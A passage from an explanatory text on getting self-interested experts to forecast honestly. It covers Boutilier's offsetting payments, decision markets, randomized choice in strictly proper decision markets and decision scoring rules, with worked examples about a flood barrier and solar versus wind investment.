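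*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier 2011) proposes offsetting the expert's stake in the decision. In its example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about rain before choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor's payment and the forecaster's own benefit from the decision must add up to a proper scoring rule. In the same way, the town could pay Ann her quadratic score, plus 1 if it doesn't build the barrier. She then gets 1 from the decision either way, so only the score gives her a reason to prefer one report to another.

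The town has to know what the barrier is worth to Ann, but it can't just ask her, because she would exaggerate to get more compensation. If the town assumes 1 and the true figure is 1.1, she still gains 0.1 when it builds, and is willing to misreport by up to 0.22. Multiplying the score by 20 reduces that limit to 0.05, so she can tip only decisions that were already close. Boutilier derives general limits of this kind, and shows that the penalty for lying needs to be steep only near the thresholds where the decision changes.

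Boutilier's method also requires that the decision not affect the event being forecast. It can work for rain or a rising river, but not for a company choosing between two investments, because the outcomes it needs to forecast depend on which one it chooses.

### When the decision determines which forecast gets tested

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which experts forecast the results of each possible action. The group takes the action that looks best, pays for the forecasts about it and cancels the rest, since nobody will learn what the other actions would have led to. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this gives experts a reason to lie even if they don't care what the group does.

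*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever seems likelier to make a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to report agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. The company pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast, as measured by the quadratic scoring rule.

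| | Forecast for solar | Forecast for wind | Company chooses | Expert's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert is honest | 1/3 | 2/5 | Wind | 0 |
| Expert lies about wind | 1/3 | 0 | Solar | 2/9 |

If the expert reports honestly, they correct a bad forecast about solar but get nothing for it, because the company then chooses wind. If the expert falsely claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, which tests the corrected forecast. The lie lowers the company's chance of a profit from 2/5 to 1/3.

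Chen and colleagues prove that a strictly proper decision market must give every action some chance of being chosen. Suppose the company chooses the less promising investment 1 per cent of the time, and multiplies the payment by 100 when it does. The expert then earns 0.01 × 100 × 2/9 = 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast, even if wind looks better, and so gains nothing by lying to get solar chosen. But to keep the experts honest, the company must sometimes take an action it believes to be worse. This may be acceptable for small, repeated choices, but it is hardly acceptable for a decision about a war or a bridge.

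A decision maker who doesn't want to randomize can ask a single expert to recommend an action. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study how to pay an expert who recommends an action and predicts its results. They show that a payment that never encourages a bad recommendation can strictly reward honesty about the action's expected utility, but not about any other feature of its results. For example, suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes, while a bad action has one certain outcome. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast scores 0.1 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one. An expert paid by this rule will recommend the bad action because its result is easier to predict.

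The payments that work are equivalent to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. An expert who owns shares wants the project to succeed and so recommends the best action. If the price rises with each share, an expert who thinks a share is worth $40 will keep buying until the price reaches $40, which reveals the project's expected value. With several experts, the decision maker must not let anyone profit from the project's failure, which rules out *short-selling* (betting that the shares will fall).

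Chen and colleagues, like Oesterheld and Conitzer, assume that the experts have no interest in the decision beyond their payments. A share in the town's overall benefit would encourage Ann to be honest only if it outweighed her personal gain from the barrier. Shares also require an agreed measure of success. A company can use its profits, and a planner with settled values can use those values. Ada and Ben would first have to agree on how to weigh a tractor against a barn.
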